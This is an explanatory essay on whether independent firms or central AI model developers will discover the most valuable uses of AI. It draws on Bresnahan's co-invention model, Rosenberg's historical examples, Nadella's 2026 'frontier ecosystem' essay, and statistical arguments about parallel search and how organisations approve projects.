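# Who finds the valuable uses of AI: ecosystems of firms and central model developers

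## The argument and the terms it uses

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the leading general AI models. Millions of other businesses and people pay to use those models, or download free ones and run them on their own machines. Economists and executives disagree about who will find the most valuable uses. One answer, which draws on economic ideas much older than AI, is that businesses and ordinary users will find most of them, because the uses are thinly scattered across the economy and nobody can foresee them. Supporters of this answer speak of an ecosystem, meaning the independent firms, users and suppliers that build on shared models without a common plan.

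### General technologies and the inventing that users do

The argument treats AI as a general-purpose technology, a category that economic historians use for a few inventions of unusual reach. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives three marks of such a technology: many people use it, it keeps improving, and it makes further innovation possible in the sectors that apply it. Steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet are among the board's examples. Improvements in the technology and inventions in the sectors around it raise each other's value, and the board traces sustained economic growth to that pairing. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has no connection with the GPT in the names of OpenAI's models.)

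Much of the inventing therefore happens far from the original inventor. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) observed that technical progress alone seldom makes an invention economically important. Users make it valuable through their own experiments and discoveries. Bresnahan and Greenstein called this co-invention and warned that it can be complex and uncertain, and can delay the whole process.

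Suppose a wholesaler of plumbing parts takes four hundred orders a day by phone and text message, many from plumbers who know a part only by its nickname or who send a photograph of a broken one. The model developer is the company that trained a model able to read such messages. A twelve-person software company that builds an ordering tool on that model and sells it to wholesalers is an application firm. The wholesaler would also be an application firm if its own staff had built the tool. The tool probably saves very little on the first day. Somebody has to write down which nickname means which valve, decide which orders a clerk must still check, settle who pays when the wrong part goes out, and find other work for the people who used to answer the phones. The model developer does none of this work, which is called co-invention.

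### Invention, application and adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into three stages, which they call invention, innovation and diffusion. Plainer names for the last two are "application" and "adoption". A review in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work, gives an example of each stage from law. Making the next version of a large language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

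In a later guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion again. Individuals have to learn how to use a product, which happens slowly but fairly predictably. Organisations and legal systems may also have to change, which often takes collective action and is much harder to predict. A slide deck by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each step and a way to measure it. The last column below applies the scheme to the wholesaler.

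| Step | Narayanan's example | Narayanan's measure | The plumbing wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | A model that can read a plumber's message |
| Application: products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The ordering tool |
| Adoption: early users | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Clerks trying the tool on real orders |
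| Adoption: adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | New rules for checking, liability and staffing |

A high benchmark score is evidence about invention but little else. Narayanan gives the example of the bar exam, which AI can pass, though lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A developer can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people almost overnight without those people changing how they work. How fast they do change is a separate and contested question.

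The stages classify activities, and one company may take part in several. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that model developers have begun to work in the later stages. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work directly with farmers on personalised recommendations for applying pesticide. A model developer that does this gains some of the knowledge that, according to the ecosystem argument, others would hold.

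### The premises

The argument starts from the premise that nobody, including the inventor, can list the uses of a general technology in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on what 2026 would look like. They judge that its predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but that its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. They add that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it illustrates the difference between knowing what a model will be able to do and knowing what people will do with it.

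The argument assumes scattered knowledge as well as limited foresight. Timothy Bresnahan's *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* describes an economy in which each firm knows its own technical needs and opportunities for invention, but not those of firms in other industries. An ordinary market can work well under these conditions because buyers and sellers need to know little beyond their own affairs and the price. Inventing for an unfamiliar industry also requires what Bresnahan calls entrepreneurial knowledge, an understanding of what other firms need and could do, before any market connects them. This understanding becomes scarcer as knowledge is more widely distributed, so an early inventor may lack the knowledge needed to anticipate later uses.

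The argument needs both premises. If uses were unforeseeable but all the relevant knowledge sat in one place, a model developer could run the experiments itself and keep whatever worked. If knowledge were scattered but the uses were obvious to the people who held it, the developer could simply ask them. The case for an ecosystem is strongest where the wholesaler's staff have knowledge the developer lacks and cannot tell which of it matters until they have tried the tool.

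The next step in the argument is parallel search, the claim that many independent trials will find more valuable uses than a single plan would. A rich company can set up a thousand internal projects, so a large number of trials is not enough to support this claim. Firms with different customers, budgets and hunches must also try things that a single management would never have approved. Independent firms will also repeat one another's failures without knowing it, so the premise holds only if the extra variety is worth more than the duplicated effort.

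Finally, the trials have to be affordable, which depends on cheap supply. A small firm that can rent a capable model for a few hundred dollars can test an idea that would never justify training its own model. Renting makes the ecosystem depend on the model developers, who set the prices and terms. Firms can reduce that dependence by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt them.

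Supporters conclude from these premises that an ecosystem will find more value than a central developer. The comparison assumes that both have the same models to work with, since nobody in this debate claims that ordinary firms, such as plumbing wholesalers, would have invented language models.

### Finding a use, building it and profiting from it

"More value" hides an ambiguity, and so does the question of who wins. Three claims often travel together:

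- Users and application firms *discover* most of the valuable uses.
- They *build* the products and processes that serve those uses.
- They *keep* most of the resulting profit.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A clerk at the wholesaler may notice that the model is good at identifying broken parts from photographs, and the developer may then add the feature to its own product and sell it to every wholesaler in the country. Or the application firm may build the tool and prosper until the developer raises its prices and takes most of the margin. The developer may also spot the use first, in its records of what customers ask for, but let others build the tool because the market is too small for it. So evidence that users discovered a use doesn't show who earned money from it, and a developer's large profits don't prove that the developer had the ideas.

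"Outperform" can refer to the total value of all the uses found, to their breadth across firms, industries and regions, or to the speed with which people find them. In the history of the web and mobile computing, the most widespread uses were not the ones that created the most value. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin compared incremental co-invention, which makes modest improvements, with novel co-invention, which produces something new, using data on which efforts had succeeded by 2013. Incremental co-invention was spread widely across regions, industries and firms. Novel co-invention rarely succeeded but created the most value in aggregate, so the total value stayed concentrated in a few places and companies. This result gives reason to doubt that widespread use of AI means its value is widely spread too. It does not favour central planning either, since the rare successes may still come from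 firms that no planner would have picked.

None of these measures is profit. An ecosystem could find far more value than a central developer but earn very little from it, if competition leads application firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices.

### Nadella's essay

The best-known recent statement of the case is "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", an essay that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, posted on X on 14 June 2026. It drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything'*. Nadella warned of a world in which companies in every sector cede value to "a few models that eat everything they see". He argued that the goal should instead be "a frontier ecosystem, not just a frontier model", so that value reaches every company, industry and country (quoted in The Tribune's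 *Building a frontier ecosystem over models essential for global economic value*).

Nadella compared the danger with outsourcing in the early years of globalisation. A company that sends work elsewhere can lose the know-how it gained from doing it, and if enough companies do so, the whole industry is left without that know-how. With AI, the worry is that firms will feed their expertise into outside models until any competitor can buy it. The parallel is suggestive, but many firms outsourced because it was cheaper, and their customers often gained.

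As a remedy, Nadella proposes that each firm own a "learning loop". As The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* describes it, a firm writes private tests of whether AI is improving the results the business cares about, trains or adjusts models on its own data, and stores what the organisation knows in a form that people and software can query. Alongside its human capital, it builds "token capital", Nadella's name for AI capabilities that the firm owns and controls. According to the essay, a firm may hand over a task or even a whole job, "but you can never offload your learning". The firm has succeeded if it can replace the underlying model without losing the knowledge it has built on top.

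In December, Nadella's *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (2026) gave an example, a system for processing trade claims that the consumer goods company Unilever built with a Microsoft team. They began with a frontier model, made a benchmark for the task, and collected claims data and records of the system's runs. They then tuned open-weight models until these roughly matched the frontier model on that benchmark at a fraction of the cost, though Nadella gives no figures. Unilever kept control of the intellectual property. The case is relevant to who builds an application and who keeps the gains, but hardly to who discovers new uses, since Unilever was already processing trade claims. Nadella does regard such savings as only a beginning, and expects cheaper AI to let firms rethink work they designed around the limits of human time and attention.

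The June essay also rests partly on Nadella's claim that if a few models take all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". That could be right or wrong regardless of whether ecosystems or central developers are better at finding valuable uses.

Microsoft has a great deal to gain from the conclusion. *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (Battelle, 2026) notes that the company had announced its own models for businesses the week before, under the label "hill-climbing machine", Nadella's term for the learning loop. In an interview with the technology analyst Ben Thompson in early June, Nadella spoke of building one shared learning system in which every customer could have its own such machine (Bu Shuqing, *微软CEO深度访谈*, "In-depth interview with Microsoft's CEO"). By October, revenue from Azure, the company's cloud computing business, had passed $100 billion, and customers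 were paying for more than 30 million seats of its Copilot assistant for office work, according to Open Magazine's *Microsoft's AI strategy*. The Decoder judged that Microsoft's own models lagged behind the competition and that the company was trying to keep businesses tied to its cloud and tools. Advice to treat the underlying model as replaceable suits a seller in that position, because a firm that follows it may become less dependent on OpenAI or Anthropic and more dependent on Microsoft. Microsoft's interest doesn't weaken the premises about foresight and local knowledge, but they need support from people with less at stake.

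Battelle also raised the obvious objection: if Anthropic and OpenAI serve large companies better than anyone else, that may just be progress. The opposing position goes further, holding that AI makes central discovery and control more efficient and that the model developers will absorb the best applications as their models and products improve. The efficiency claim rests on an argument, made by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, that AI can move knowledge to the centre that once only people on the spot could use.

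## Why inventors rarely foresee the main uses

The evidence on how well inventors foresee the uses of a general technology is largely historical. *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), by the Stanford University economist Nathan Rosenberg, collects many of the cases. Rosenberg focused more on innovations that succeed than on the many that fail, and he found that even after an invention plainly worked, the people closest to it often had little idea what it would become. The table below gives seven of his examples.

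| Invention | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | A pump for flooded mines | Power for factories, railways, ships and electricity generation |
| Telephone | Alexander Graham Bell titled his 1876 patent "Improvements in Telegraphy"; the telegraph company Western Union declined to buy it for $100,000 | Ordinary conversation, and later fax and mobile phones |
| Radio | Guglielmo Marconi expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to send private messages where wires could not go | Public broadcasting |
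| Jet engine | In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged a gas turbine for aircraft impractical, at 15 pounds of weight per horsepower | Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower |
| Computer | Before 1950 the prevailing view was that a few machines could meet world demand | Business records, and then most office work |
| Transistor | Reporting its announcement, The New York Times suggested better hearing aids | The basis of modern computers |
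| Laser | Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first saw no reason to patent it | Telephone transmission, surgery, compact discs, printing and cloth cutting |

Lawyers at Bell Labs reasoned that light waves had never mattered to communications. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which sends laser light through glass, went into service in 1988 and could carry 40,000.

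Experts in the technology did no better. Howard Aiken, a Harvard physics instructor and computing pioneer, thought of the computer as a device for solving scientific equations. As late as 1956 he said that if the same basic design also suited a department store's billing, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered".

### What makes the uses hard to see

Rosenberg gives several reasons for these failures. One is that new technologies usually arrive in a primitive form. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes, stretched more than 100 feet and was bound to break down often. Rosenberg thinks the people who saw a tiny market for that machine may well have been right, but they failed to imagine how small, cheap and reliable later computers would be. The academy's committee made the same kind of mistake about the jet engine.

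An invention's main use may also depend on another invention that does not yet exist. Lasers were useless for telephone calls without optical fibre, and in the early 1960s fibre was too crude for the job. To foresee this use, the lawyers would have had to predict both better fibre and its combination with the laser. An invention sometimes prompts people to search for its complements, but the time they take to develop varies widely. Cheap electricity led almost immediately to an electrochemical industry that made aluminium, while the electric motor took much longer.

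In medicine, even a product's basic properties can take decades to discover. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before researchers established that it reduces heart attacks. Drug companies introduced beta blockers for two heart conditions, and doctors now use them for more than twenty conditions, including high blood pressure and alcoholism.

People also tend to describe a new thing in terms of an old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, they thought of railways as feeders for the canals, to be built where the ground was too rough for a waterway. Inventors encourage this habit because they are often trying to solve one narrow problem, as the builders of the first steam engines were.

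The last difficulty Rosenberg describes is identifying a human need. Marconi understood the physics of radio, but David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little schooling, pictured it bringing music and news into every household. American companies pioneered the video recorder as equipment for television stations. Some of their developers also saw the possible home market, but the companies gave up on it before they had a usable product. Matsushita and Sony went on to make thousands of small improvements, confident from their manufacturing experience that they could bring down the cost.

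Only some of these difficulties favour an ecosystem. The mistakes about the computer and the jet engine were largely about how far the technology would improve, which a model developer can probably judge better than its customers can. But the developer is an outsider to other industries, so it has no such advantage in foreseeing their needs and complementary inventions. Even so, the person who sees a use the inventor missed may work for a large firm. Sarnoff's vision prevailed because he led RCA, a large corporation, and Matsushita and Sony were also large.

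### Bresnahan's model

Rosenberg prefers to call much of this ignorance rather than uncertainty, since decision-makers lack even rough probabilities for what might happen. Timothy Bresnahan turned the ignorance into a term in a profit calculation. His starting point is entrepreneurial knowledge, the understanding of what firms in other industries need and could invent. Bresnahan (2010), in *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, an early draft of his published chapter, writes an inventor's expected return as

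V × λ × K − r

- V is the total value created.
- λ (lambda) is the share of that value the inventor keeps after imitators, partners and others have taken theirs.
- K is the inventor's knowledge, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The K that matters most here is the probability the inventor puts on a partner in another industry making an invention that fits.
- r is the cost of research and development.

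When there are several possible outcomes, such as inventing alone or alongside a partner, the inventor calculates V × λ × K for each, adds the results and subtracts the cost once.

Suppose an engineering firm could develop a new sensor worth $40 million on its own. A food company could invent a packing process that uses the sensor, and the two inventions together would be worth $200 million. Each side would have to spend $60 million and would keep half of whatever value results. A mining company could also invent something that uses the sensor, but that pair would be worth only $130 million.

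| The engineering firm's position | Calculation | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| It knows what the food company could do (K = 1) and keeps half | 200 × ½ − 60 | 40 |
| It knows of no partner (K = 0) and keeps half | 40 × ½ − 60 | −40 |
| It knows of no partner (K = 0) and keeps everything | 40 − 60 | −20 |
| It knows what the mining company could do (K = 1) and keeps half | 130 × ½ − 60 | 5 |

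If the engineering firm knows about the food company, it invests. If it knows of no partner, it expects to earn only the value of the sensor by itself, so it doesn't invest. If it is unsure, these numbers mean it has to think the partnership more likely than not before the investment pays. Deciding not to invest isn't foolish, because no single person has the information to work out that the two inventions would together cost 120 and create 200.

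The usual remedy for too little invention is to let inventors keep more of the value, for example through stronger patents. That does little good when the first inventor doesn't know about the second. Raising the engineering firm's share from 50 to 60 per cent adds 20 to its return when it knows about the food company, but only 4 when it doesn't. Bresnahan calls this "pushing on a rope". A larger share for the first inventor can also do harm, because it leaves less for the second. The food company needs at least 30 per cent of the 200 to cover its cost, so it would stay out if a patent gave the engineering firm more than 70 per cent.

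The engineering firm also can't solve this problem by buying its partner. The economist Benjamin Jones points out in *Comment on "Generality, Recombination, and Reuse"* (2012) that a merger solves a dispute over shares but not this problem, because the firm doesn't know whom to merge with. A model developer would face the same difficulty if it tried to enter the best applications through acquisitions before anyone had found them.

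The engineering firm already knows the mining company and expects a gain of 5, so it builds the sensor for mines. Once the sensor is on sale, the food company can examine it instead of imagining it. The food company spends 60, keeps 100 and gains 40. In Bresnahan's terms, the first sale has turned scarce entrepreneurial knowledge into market knowledge, which anyone can get by looking at the market.

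Bresnahan calls this a circuitous route and describes it in three parts:

- **Inversion:** the less valuable use comes first, because somebody can see it and it pays.
- **Decentralisation:** other inventors, whom the first one neither planned for nor coordinated, find the more valuable uses.
- **Acceleration:** once people realise that the technology is general, improving it and inventing for it both become more profitable, and each encourages the other.

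The route can fail. In the example, if the sensor and the mining invention together were worth less than 120, neither company would cover its costs and nobody would build the sensor, however useful it might have been to the food industry. Even when the route works, the best use arrives later than it would have if one person had known everything. Bresnahan counts that delay as a loss to society. He treats decentralisation as a way of coping with scattered knowledge and does not claim that it would do better than a planner who knew what everyone knows.

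Inversion is the normal outcome in the model only under the further assumption that the most valuable uses tend to be the hardest to foresee. Bresnahan suggests that this happens when the customers with the most to gain have to experiment before they can benefit at all. His 1996 study with Shane Greenstein provides some evidence, since it found that the most valuable computer applications were also the hardest to invent.

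### Three inversions in computing

Bresnahan tests the model on what he considers the three most important computing technologies for office work: business mainframes, personal computers and the mass-market internet.

Scientists and engineers built the first electronic computers, often with military money, to prepare artillery tables and design the hydrogen bomb. The mathematics was very hard, but the need for a calculating machine was obvious. The use of computers for business records was less obvious, even to IBM, which already sold electromechanical equipment for processing such records and knew the customers well. It put nearly all its research into improving that equipment. IBM did work with Aiken on a large calculator in the late 1930s, but the calculator was for physics, and Aiken had approached IBM only after another company turned him down. The scientists' openness made it possible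 to adapt computers for business. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted everyone to be able to use the design of the stored-program computer, and after about 1951 IBM and many rivals raced to develop business versions.

The personal computer began with hobbyists. The Apple II of the late 1970s had colour graphics, which suited games, and a screen only 40 characters wide, which was awkward for documents and spreadsheets. A 1978 press release suggested using the machine for games, teaching, household budgets and, with extra parts, controlling heating and burglar alarms. Sellers of computers that ran CP/M, the other leading system, admitted they were leaving others to work out what the machines were for. Michael Shrayer wrote the first word processor for personal computers because he needed to print manuals for his other software. New firms then brought out the VisiCalc spreadsheet and the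 WordStar word processor, which turned the personal computer into an office tool. According to *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, many of the industry's founders disliked this change.

Many people did see the broad opportunity of the internet. Throughout the 1980s and early 1990s, banks tried to build home banking, and publishers formed ventures with AT&T and IBM to sell news and entertainment online. AOL and Microsoft's MSN offered closed online services, whose owners contracted with the companies that supplied content and shops. These companies knew which kinds of application would be valuable, but not which mixture would attract a mass audience or how anyone would make money from it.

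Meanwhile, scientists were improving an open network for their own purposes. CERN, the European physics laboratory, paid for the World Wide Web so that physicists could share data. A laboratory at the University of Illinois then produced an easy-to-use browser, largely by combining existing parts. One of the browser's inventors at first looked for work in interactive television, then fashionable in Silicon Valley. Investors easily saw the browser's business potential once two million people were using it.

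This third case is less clear-cut than Bresnahan's account suggests. The closed services lacked knowledge, but they also insisted on control, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. In April 1995 Bill Gates complained to colleagues at Microsoft that FedEx had put its parcel-tracking page on the web, whereas getting it onto MSN would have taken programming and negotiation. MSN could have carried parcel tracking without anyone at Microsoft foreseeing it, if outside firms had had an easier way to add their services. Bresnahan himself blames a combination of slightly inadequate knowledge and slightly too much control, and he concedes that AOL did not fail as a business.

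An AI model developer that offers open access on simple terms can benefit from the uses people find without knowing what most of them are. So an ecosystem of firms would have less of an advantage over such a developer than over a company that approves each application.

### Two plans that succeeded

Bresnahan calls the opposite approach a planned initiative, in which one company designs a general technology to suit the particular kinds of inventors it expects to build on it. This works only if the company has enough entrepreneurial knowledge at the start. He describes two planned initiatives that succeeded in computing.

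After scientists had shown what an electronic computer could do, IBM added its long experience with business customers, so for a time one company understood both the technology and the people who would use it. IBM sold mainframe hardware, software and storage that worked together, so a customer could begin with a simple list of who owed money and later build a system for granting credit on top of it. If the experiment worked, the customer could move to a larger machine without starting again. Bresnahan says the plan succeeded "admirably" until the late 1980s.

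The other was Apple's progress from the iPod to the iPhone. Apple could build on several things that already existed, including cheap storage and, later, mobile networks. It understood what music companies wanted. Consumer demand for songs and games was also easier to predict than an office's need for software, and games were an important early use of the phone.

Both plans relied on the work of earlier inventors who had no such plan. IBM built on the scientists' machines, and Apple entered after other digital music players had failed with customers or the studios. Their success is evidence that one company can do very well once the main facts about demand are available.

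Bresnahan makes a similar point with the minicomputer, a smaller machine that engineers sold mainly to other engineers. The sellers understood the buyers' problems because they shared them, so they needed no elaborate arrangements for learning about their customers. By analogy, a model developer should be good at foreseeing what programmers will want, since it employs many of them, but much worse at foreseeing what a plumbing wholesaler will want.

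### Are the famous mistakes a fair sample?

Rosenberg admitted that his evidence was "anecdotal", though he had deliberately included many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. In a comment printed with Rosenberg's paper, the economist Luc Soete asked whether historians write about exactly those technologies whose effects surprised everyone. He wanted a fuller list of major technologies, chosen by stated criteria, before accepting the general claim.

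The criticism is a good one, since an invention that does what its inventor said it would makes a dull story. A collection of surprises shows that experts can miss the main use of something important, but not how often they do. Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who knows that computers ended up in offices will read the Apple press release as a failure, even though it was right about games and, though early, about household finance.

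Bresnahan's cases are somewhat better evidence, because he chose the three office technologies for their importance. He acknowledges that he was looking for scarce knowledge "where I expect to find it", and to compensate he compares the office technologies with other kinds of computing. Foresight was good where engineers served engineers, fairly good in consumer entertainment and poor in office work. Since all these cases involve broadly the same technology, the comparison suggests that foresight depended on how well sellers understood their customers. But there are only six cases, all from one industry, and Bresnahan himself judged decades later who had known what.

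The economic historian Joel Mokyr, another commentator on Rosenberg's paper, mentioned a less selective figure: 70 per cent of new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within a year, even though their makers know their customers well. These companies expected demand that never came, whereas the ecosystem argument is about valuable uses that nobody expected. The figure therefore supports that argument only as a general warning about forecasts of demand.

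Some technical change is fairly predictable. Soete contrasted drug research, which proceeds by trial and error, with chip design, where engineers follow a steady path towards smaller parts. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996), a magazine article on invention, adds that inventors tend to work on visible bottlenecks. In the 1930s American aircraft makers all knew that fixed wheels slowed their planes down, but they could not tell which remedy would win. The designer John Northrop put streamlined covers over the wheels from 1931 until 1934, and then his company gradually changed to wheels that folded away. The folding gear was prone to leaks until the rubber O-ring arrived in 1940.

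However, nobody doubted what the landing gear was for. Chip designers can also predict the next chip without knowing what people will do with it, and Kokotajlo's forecasts about AI have the same gap. So being able to predict technical progress does little to help predict its uses. The historical record supports the claim that inventors often miss valuable uses in industries they do not know, and that uses in offices have been especially hard to foresee. It does not establish that inventors usually miss the most valuable use of their inventions.

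### When the technology is general from the start

Large language models do not fit the beginning of Bresnahan's story very well. Their developers raised money on the promise of a general tool, without first having to find a specific use, like draining flooded mines, that would pay for it. The engineering firm in the example never builds its sensor because it doesn't know of a partner, but that problem has largely gone. People still have to find good applications for a tool that already exists.

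Making a tool general does not make it much easier to find its valuable uses. The early computer was a general calculating engine, and the web's inventors meant the web to be entirely general too. Bresnahan writes that scientists often make a tool general because they suspect that others will find their own uses for it. He also remarks that the founders of the personal computer industry had office work in mind only in the sense that they had everything in mind. A developer can promise that a model will help with any task without knowing which tasks will matter. Generative AI has already had some popular uses that few people expected.

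A more serious challenge to the argument is that AI developers can watch their customers. In Bresnahan's model, a technologist who sees what people buy can start to ask what small change they would pay for. A company that runs its AI model on its own servers could learn far more, because customers' requests pass through its machines, although contracts and privacy rules may limit what it can examine. Anyone could see what the early users of the computer and the web were doing, but a developer's usage records are private, so it may learn about a promising new use before other firms do, an advantage that neither the physicists nor the founders of Apple had.

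IBM offers some evidence of how far such an advantage goes. It had its sales staff learn how customers used their computers and let them influence the direction of technical work. Bresnahan calls the outcome "a mixed success". IBM still found it hard to tell which improvements new kinds of application would need, and it often copied the valuable ones after competitors had introduced them. It did much better once a customer's experiment had worked. For instance, when customers' computer departments reported that designing new systems had become a bottleneck, IBM supplied better tools for programmers, including the database management system.

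Watching how customers used its products helped IBM most after those customers had discovered new uses. A model developer can collect information faster and in far more detail than a sales force could, so it may respond to customers' discoveries sooner and miss fewer of them. Its records, however, cover only what people have already tried to do with its models. They will show that a wholesaler's clerks keep uploading photographs of broken valves, but not a use that depends on a change the wholesaler has not yet made to its business.

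## Why many independent searchers can beat one planner

Some uses of AI can't be found in a developer's records, so somebody has to try them. The case for leaving this to many independent firms is partly statistical. When only the best result matters, more attempts raise it, even if the people making them are no more skilled.

### The best of many tries

Suppose many software firms each build an ordering tool for plumbing wholesalers, and the quality of the tools follows a normal distribution, so most are mediocre, a few are useless and a few are excellent. If we score each tool by how many standard deviations it is above or below the average, a single firm can expect a score of zero. The best of 10 tools will score about 1.54 on average, the best of 100 about 2.51 and the best of 1,000 about 3.24, which only about one tool in 1,700 reaches.

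Wholesalers now have 1,000 tools to choose from and can all buy the best one, even though the average tool is as mediocre as before. Parallel search is useful because good results spread through sales or imitation, while failures cost only what people spent on them. Where each firm has to use its own result, the average matters more than the best.

The advantage of having many searchers depends on how many of them try to meet the same need. If a thousand firms are spread across a thousand trades, each trade gets one try, and the expected result is only average. This is a problem for the ecosystem argument, which also holds that the valuable uses are thinly spread. The smallest markets may have too few searchers to benefit from multiple tries, and the case for an ecosystem there then depends on how much each searcher knows.

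### When the searchers think alike

These figures assume that the searchers' results are independent. If one company pays for all 1,000 projects, the same executives choose them, and a mistaken belief about what customers want can cause all of them to fail.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two searchers' results, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Each result has a part that all searchers share and a part of its own. Adding searchers can't improve the shared part, because it is the same for all of them. It can only improve the best of the individual parts, which have a standard deviation of √(1−ρ). The expected best result is therefore the figure for independent searchers multiplied by √(1−ρ).

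| Searchers | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

A thousand searchers whose results have a correlation of 0.8 can expect a best score of 1.45, which is lower than ten independent searchers can expect. It would take about 2,000 of the correlated searchers to match the ten.

Separate ownership does not guarantee independence. The American companies that pioneered the video recorder were rivals, yet they all gave up on the home market. An ecosystem of firms that read the same reports and copy the same successful start-up may also have a high ρ.

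### What the extra tries cost

Going from 10 independent searchers to 100 raises the expected quality of the best result by 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.73, although the cost grows tenfold each time. Suppose each try costs $10,000 and each standard deviation of quality is worth $1 million. The expected return after costs would be $1.44 million for 10 tries and $1.51 million for 100, but 1,000 tries would lose $6.76 million. If the winning tool could spread so widely that a standard deviation was worth $100 million, 1,000 tries would return $314 million, against $250 million for 100. Cheaper tries also favor a larger number of searchers.

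Independent searchers waste some of their effort repeating one another's failures because they do not see them. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, a field experiment in a computational biology software tournament, compared disclosing solutions during the tournament with disclosing them only at the end. Disclosure only at the end attracted more entrants, who worked harder and experimented more independently. They produced diverse approaches but also put considerable effort into poor ones. A planner can prevent this waste by telling everyone what has failed, but this also tells them where to look, which raises ρ.

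The planner may also have better ideas on average. If a developer's 1,000 projects have a correlation of 0.8 and compete with those of 1,000 independent firms, its average idea has to be 1.79 standard deviations better than theirs for it to draw level, which means its average project would have to beat about 96 per cent of the firms' projects. That is a large advantage, but few real firms are fully independent. If the correlation among the firms is 0.5, the developer needs an advantage of only 0.84 standard deviations, enough for its average project to beat 80 per cent of theirs. An advantage of that size is plausible for programming tools but much less so for plumbing supplies.

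### Two approvals or one

Somebody has to agree to fund an idea before anyone can try it. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organisation's structure affects such decisions, given that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In what they call a polyarchy, several decision-makers can each approve a project on their own, so a project that one rejects may find support from another. For example, development of the telephone continued after Western Union declined to buy Bell's patent.

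Suppose two evaluators judge projects independently, and each approves 60 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. In a hierarchy, where both must approve, 36 per cent of good projects (0.6 × 0.6) and 9 per cent of bad ones go ahead. In a polyarchy, where either can approve, only projects that both reject are stopped, so 84 per cent of good projects and 51 per cent of bad ones go ahead. Neither arrangement is better at telling good projects from bad, but the hierarchy rejects more good ones and the polyarchy approves more bad ones.

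Which of these is worse depends on the stakes. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposals are good, and each bad one loses 1 if it goes ahead.

| | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Net gain if a good project earns 20 | Net gain if a good project earns 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 3.6 | 8.1 | 63.9 | 2.7 |
| Polyarchy | 8.4 | 45.9 | 122.1 | −20.7 |

An ecosystem and a head office do equally well when a good project earns about 7.9 times what a bad one loses, and above that ratio the ecosystem does better. It therefore suits searches in which a few large successes cover the losses from many small failures, which is how its supporters picture the search for uses of AI. A cautious head office may do better with modest improvements, such as those to a payroll system.

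With ten independent evaluators, any of whom can approve a project, almost every good project goes ahead, but so do 97 per cent of the bad ones. The investors then screen out very little, which leaves the screening to customers. In a later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added committees and the cost of evaluation, and worked out the best size for each kind of organisation. In this example, a committee of three that decides by majority would accept about 65 per cent of the good projects and 22 per cent of the bad. A large company can set up such committees, or give several divisions their own budgets and let each approve projects, so central ownership does not require a strict hierarchy.

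The calculation changes when failures hurt people who had no part in the decision. For example, if an ordering tool sends out the wrong gas valve, it may injure someone who has never heard of the tool. Suppose each bad project does harm worth 2 to such people, on top of the 1 that its backers lose. If a good project earns 20, society's net gain is 47.7 under the hierarchy and 30.3 under the polyarchy. The backers themselves still gain more under the polyarchy, 122.1 compared with 63.9, so they have no reason to ask for a second opinion.

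This is an argument for a second check on dangerous uses. A regulator or an insurer could carry it out instead of the model developer, and leave harmless experiments alone. Good projects may also benefit outsiders, and when those benefits are large, they again favour the polyarchy.

### Evidence from programming contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested whether adding searchers improves the best result. It might not, because each additional rival lowers everyone's chance of winning, so contestants may put in less effort. Economists had often advised organisers to admit only a few. An earlier model, in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008), included both this loss of effort and the statistical benefit of more tries, and either effect could be larger.

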